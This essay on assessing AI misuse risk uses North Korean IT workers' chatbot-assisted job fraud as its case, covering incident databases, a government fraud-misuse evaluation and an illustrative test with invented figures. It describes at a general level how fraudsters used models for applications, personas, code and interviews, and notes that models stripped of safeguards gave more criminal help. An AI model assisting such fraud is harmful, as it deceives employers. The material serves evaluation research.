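A larger study has a similar gap. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from two public databases and found malicious use in 198 of them. Only three incidents involved a system that produced code, so the researchers merged the code category with text. By contrast, programming made up 90 per cent of the activity in Anthropic's data on the North Korean workers.

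Li and colleagues explain that such cases seldom appear partly because both databases treat an incident as a single event, which tends to exclude gradual harm, such as the scheme's accumulating wages. People also hide unapproved use of AI at work, so the databases receive few reports of it even if it is common.

Even after someone reports the fraud, a database may classify it misleadingly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1201* combines the North Korean job fraud with an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations and the sale of AI-generated ransomware, because Anthropic described all three in the same report. Software classified the entry under "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", so anyone counting incidents by category would count it as a cyberattack and miss the job fraud. *FragBench* (2026), a test set based on 35 incidents, lists the North Korean fraud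 under supply-chain operations.

Incident records can still correct assessors' habits. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classifies 133 incidents and finds that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures, while academic work often focuses too much on adversarial attacks. Assessors can also ask people who deal with abuse every day. In interviews for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), trust and safety staff described a sharp rise in harmful content and a review system already short of resources. A fraud team at a hiring platform might notice a change in applications long before a journalist does.

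### Who tests for fraud now

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested AI models for misuse in fraud in some detail. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. The researchers studied incident databases and consulted police and policy experts, then chose common kinds of fraud that AI might make easier.

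The researchers divided each fraud into six stages: planning, researching the target, falsification, contact with the victim, evasion and scaling up. They wrote two questions for each stage, in one version that admitted a criminal purpose and another that sounded innocent. They also varied the supposed criminal, from a lone amateur to an organised group. Another model graded more than 20,000 responses from 14 models, using scales they had developed with experts.

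The model refused or gave only generic information in 88.5 per cent of cases. About 5.6 per cent of responses contained material a criminal could use immediately, or something more advanced. That share rose to 22.5 per cent for "uncensored" models, which had been retrained to remove their safeguards. The innocent-sounding questions got more help than the openly criminal ones.

Mai and colleagues' opening paragraph lists taking remote jobs under false identities among the ways criminals reportedly use AI, but they did not make it a scenario. Job fraud may have been large enough to qualify. The institute cites annual UK losses of £106 million from romance fraud, while the lowest estimate of the North Korean scheme's 2024 revenue was $350 million. The North Korean figure is worldwide, though, and British police presumably meet many more victims of romance scams.

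An assessor could fit much of the IT worker scheme into the institute's six stages. Inventing a persona belongs under falsification, an interview under contact with the victim, and an excuse for staying off camera under evasion. The daily work fits much less well, because a romance scammer needs to persuade the victim to pay, whereas an employer pays the North Korean worker for code that works. Mai and colleagues measured whether models supplied useful criminal information or materials. A correct repair to a website is neither, so their results don't establish how much a model helps with job fraud.

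Two broader reviews also cover fraud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses fraud, identity theft and blackmail among the criminal uses of AI-generated content, with examples such as executives who authorised transfers of millions to impostors. It warns that there is still limited systematic data on how often such crimes occur and how severe they are. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists fraud among the misuse risks of the most advanced models. Reviews of this kind don't test particular models before release.

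OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for catastrophic risks don't require a test for job fraud. Either company could still run one as part of its other safety work, and might not publish the result.

### Starting from the scheme as it stood in 2022

Suppose an assessor at the end of December 2022 had the US advisory from May, the FBI's notice from June, and a month's experience of ChatGPT. The assessor would start with the actor and look for whatever the North Korean teams had to buy, borrow or do slowly.

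The advisory from the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI contains many clues. It reports that the workers often relied on contacts abroad to find freelance jobs and deal with customers. Managers also hired outsiders to speak to customers when a North Korean might give himself away. Its warning signs include developers who bid for many projects and win few, miss deadlines, or give details that differ between profiles.

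| Bottleneck | Evidence public in 2022 | Could a language model of the time help? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming labour | Work passed to outsiders; late tasks | Somewhat, with short pieces of code and errors |
| Persuasive writing in bulk | Many bids, few accepted; reused templates | Yes |
| Conversation with clients | Text chat preferred; hired go-betweens | Yes in writing, hardly in speech |
| Consistent life stories | Details that differ between profiles | Yes |
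| Forged papers and photographs | Image-editing software; paid forgers | No |
| Accounts, addresses and banks | Borrowed or rented from real people | Hardly |

The assessor could have predicted from the first four rows that the workers would use a chatbot for applications, messages to clients, invented careers and code. OpenAI and Anthropic reported all of these in 2025. The assessor could also have guessed the kind of code, because most of the workers' projects involved mobile and web apps, according to the advisory. Frontend development was the largest category in Anthropic's later data.

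The last row also holds up fairly well, because the workers still needed someone to receive the laptop and open the bank account. An assessor who noticed this in 2022 would have had good reason to doubt that a chatbot alone could multiply the scheme's revenue.

Other parts of the later pattern don't follow from the documents. The advisory calls the workers "highly skilled", so an assessor would naturally have predicted that AI would help good programmers work faster and write better English. Anthropic instead described people who seemed unable to program without help. The advisory also concentrates on freelancers, so the assessor would have learned little about salaried jobs. The applicant who used speech recognition to feed an interviewer's questions to ChatGPT would have been hard to foresee in any detail.

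The table also doesn't show how much a model would help. An assessor could learn from it that a model would help with bids, but not whether a team would win twice as many contracts or only a few more.

### How much of this is hindsight?

Much of this reconstruction depends on hindsight. It uses two documents from 2022 because we now know they mattered. At the time, they were among a great many public warnings about crime, and nothing marked them as the ones to read.

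The documents suggest several different scenarios. The advisory also describes IT workers who shared access to servers with hackers, helped sell stolen data, laundered cryptocurrency, and helped officials obtain parts for weapons. An assessor with time for only one scenario might reasonably have chosen hacking, because a break-in sounds more dangerous than a well-written bid for a web project. The FBI notice would have drawn attention to fake voices and video, but there is still little evidence of these in the North Korean case.

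Hindsight could also affect the choice of rows. Somebody who has read Anthropic's case study will readily see "programming labour" as a bottleneck in a list of missed deadlines. Without having read it, they might attribute the missed deadlines to poor management, or to one man working for five clients.

A fairer trial would use people who don't know the outcomes. Researchers could give them 20 old advisories about different crimes, ask which bottlenecks a language model would relieve, and compare the answers with what happened. This case would be difficult to include because so many analysts have now heard of the North Korean workers. Researchers would do better to apply the method to schemes operating today, record dated predictions, and check them two years later.

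Even on a strict view, the method deserves some credit, because starting with existing illegal businesses makes assessors more likely to think of programmers who sell their work in a foreign language. Thinking of those people was the difficult part, since it takes no special insight to see that they would want a tool that writes code and English.

### An illustrative test

A developer or government institute that chose this scenario would still need something to measure. The following design is illustrative, and all its figures are invented.

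The testers recruit 400 people with weak English and little programming experience, and randomly give half the new model. The other half get what a North Korean team had before chatbots: web search, translation software, templates, and a few hours of help from an experienced programmer. If the second group didn't have such help, the comparison would exaggerate what the model adds.

Every participant takes a screening interview for a junior web developer's job at a simulated company. Those who pass spend two weeks on small, routine tasks such as correcting a form or explaining a delay to a client. Experienced managers judge the work without knowing who has the model. Participants don't need to use false names, because the test measures how well they do the job.

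| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| People who start | 200 | 200 |
| Pass the interview | 20 | 100 |
| Satisfy the managers after two weeks | 16 | 60 |
| Success among those who pass | 80% | 60% |
| Success among all who start | 8% | 30% |

A fair comparison includes everyone who started, because the model also got many weaker candidates through the interview. Across everyone who started, the model raises success from 8 to 30 per cent. With groups of this size, the uncertainty range for that increase would be roughly 15 to 29 percentage points. A manager who saw only the people who passed would think the model made them worse, because 60 per cent of its users did acceptable work, compared with 80 per cent of the others.

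The managers might work out who had the model from unusually polished messages, so the testers could ask them at the end to guess who had it. If the managers were right much more often than chance, their opinion of AI might have influenced their scores.

The test would be more informative if it also included good programmers with weak English. If the model helped them a lot and the beginners very little, it would mainly be removing a language barrier. Large gains among the beginners would support Anthropic's claim that untrained people can now hold engineering jobs.

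Two weeks is too short to show whether a worker would keep a job for a year, and volunteers may try less hard than people with a monthly quota. The test also takes too long to repeat for every small update. A developer might run it once a year, or when a model becomes much better at programming.

### What a good result could justify

Suppose the model does raise success from 8 to 30 per cent. The developer would probably advertise that increase, because the product is meant to help people with little experience do useful work. Most of those people are honest. A Vietnamese shop assistant who wants to become a web developer benefits in the same way as a North Korean worker.

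The result alone therefore can't justify withholding the model. The developer would have to show that the harm from fraudulent users outweighed the benefit to everyone else, and the test doesn't measure either.

The result could justify a warning, though, especially if the testers varied the interview format. Suppose the model raises the pass rate from 10 to 50 per cent in a written screening, but only from 10 to 12 per cent in an in-person interview. The developer could tell employers before release that written answers are no longer good evidence of an applicant's own ability. The warning wouldn't need to mention North Korea, because an employer would want to know this about any applicant.

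A large gain could give the company's investigators a reason to look for this fraud among its users from the first day. They could study the public warnings about the scheme, ask hiring platforms what they see, and prepare to recognise accounts used to write for several invented people. This would affect the shop assistant only if the investigators mistook her for a fraudster.

Finding a small gain would also be useful, because it would suggest that the workers still depended on their own training and that the developer could spend its time on something else.

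### Is choosing more scenarios worth the effort?

One objection is that the list of possible scenarios is endless. Almost every illegal business involves writing, and a language model can help with nearly all of it. Assessors could create separate tests for love letters, invoices, rental advertisements and grant applications.

An assessor can shorten the list by asking four questions before testing anything. Has an official body documented the scheme? Does it earn enough to matter? Does it lack something that a model can supply? Would the test result change what anyone does? Suppose 60 schemes are documented, 20 of those earn enough to matter, eight of those lack something a model can supply, and test results would change what someone does for three of those. At two days per scheme, one person could read about all 60 in about half a year, and only three would need a test.

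An assessor who chooses scenarios this way will miss any scheme that is undocumented or still small. The North Korean scheme would have passed the first two questions in 2022, when the advisory reported that a team could earn more than $3 million a year. A crime that AI made possible for the first time would fail the first question.

A stronger objection is that one overlooked case is weak evidence of how often assessors choose badly. The IT worker scheme attracts attention partly because developers did not seem to expect it. If their lists of scenarios had covered 95 per cent of later misuse, critics could still write about the remaining 5 per cent.

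Li and colleagues found "unanticipated use", meaning that a developer failed to foresee a plausible use of its system, in only six of 499 incidents. That count may be too low, because they worked from public reports, which rarely reveal what a developer expected. Someone who knew only that a fraudster had used a chatbot would classify the case as malicious use, whether or not the developer had foreseen it.

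To better estimate how much misuse a developer anticipates, assessors could take a random sample of later misuse and check each case against the developer's earlier list of scenarios. If 30 out of 40 cases were on the list, the estimate would be 75 per cent, with a plausible range of about 60 to 86 per cent. Outsiders can't do this unless developers publish their lists and a fair sample of the misuse they find. Until then, this case is a reason to try another way of choosing scenarios, but it doesn't show that the present way usually fails.

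The most practical objection is that monitoring misuse may take less work than predicting it. A developer can wait to see how people misuse a model and then respond, without running hundreds of tests for crimes that never happen. This is often sensible for a fraud that builds up over months.

But investigators also need to know what to look for. Anthropic first found the workers' accounts with the help of public reporting, and investigators could have found some of the same clues by spending a few days reading the 2022 advisory. So a developer might get most of the benefit of choosing the scenario from that reading, even if it never ran the 400-person test.

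Waiting for misuse to appear works less well for an open-weight model, because its developer can't monitor its use or recall copies. Employers would then have to rely on warnings and their own checks. Assessors should therefore test before release whether a beginner can pass a written interview with the model's help.
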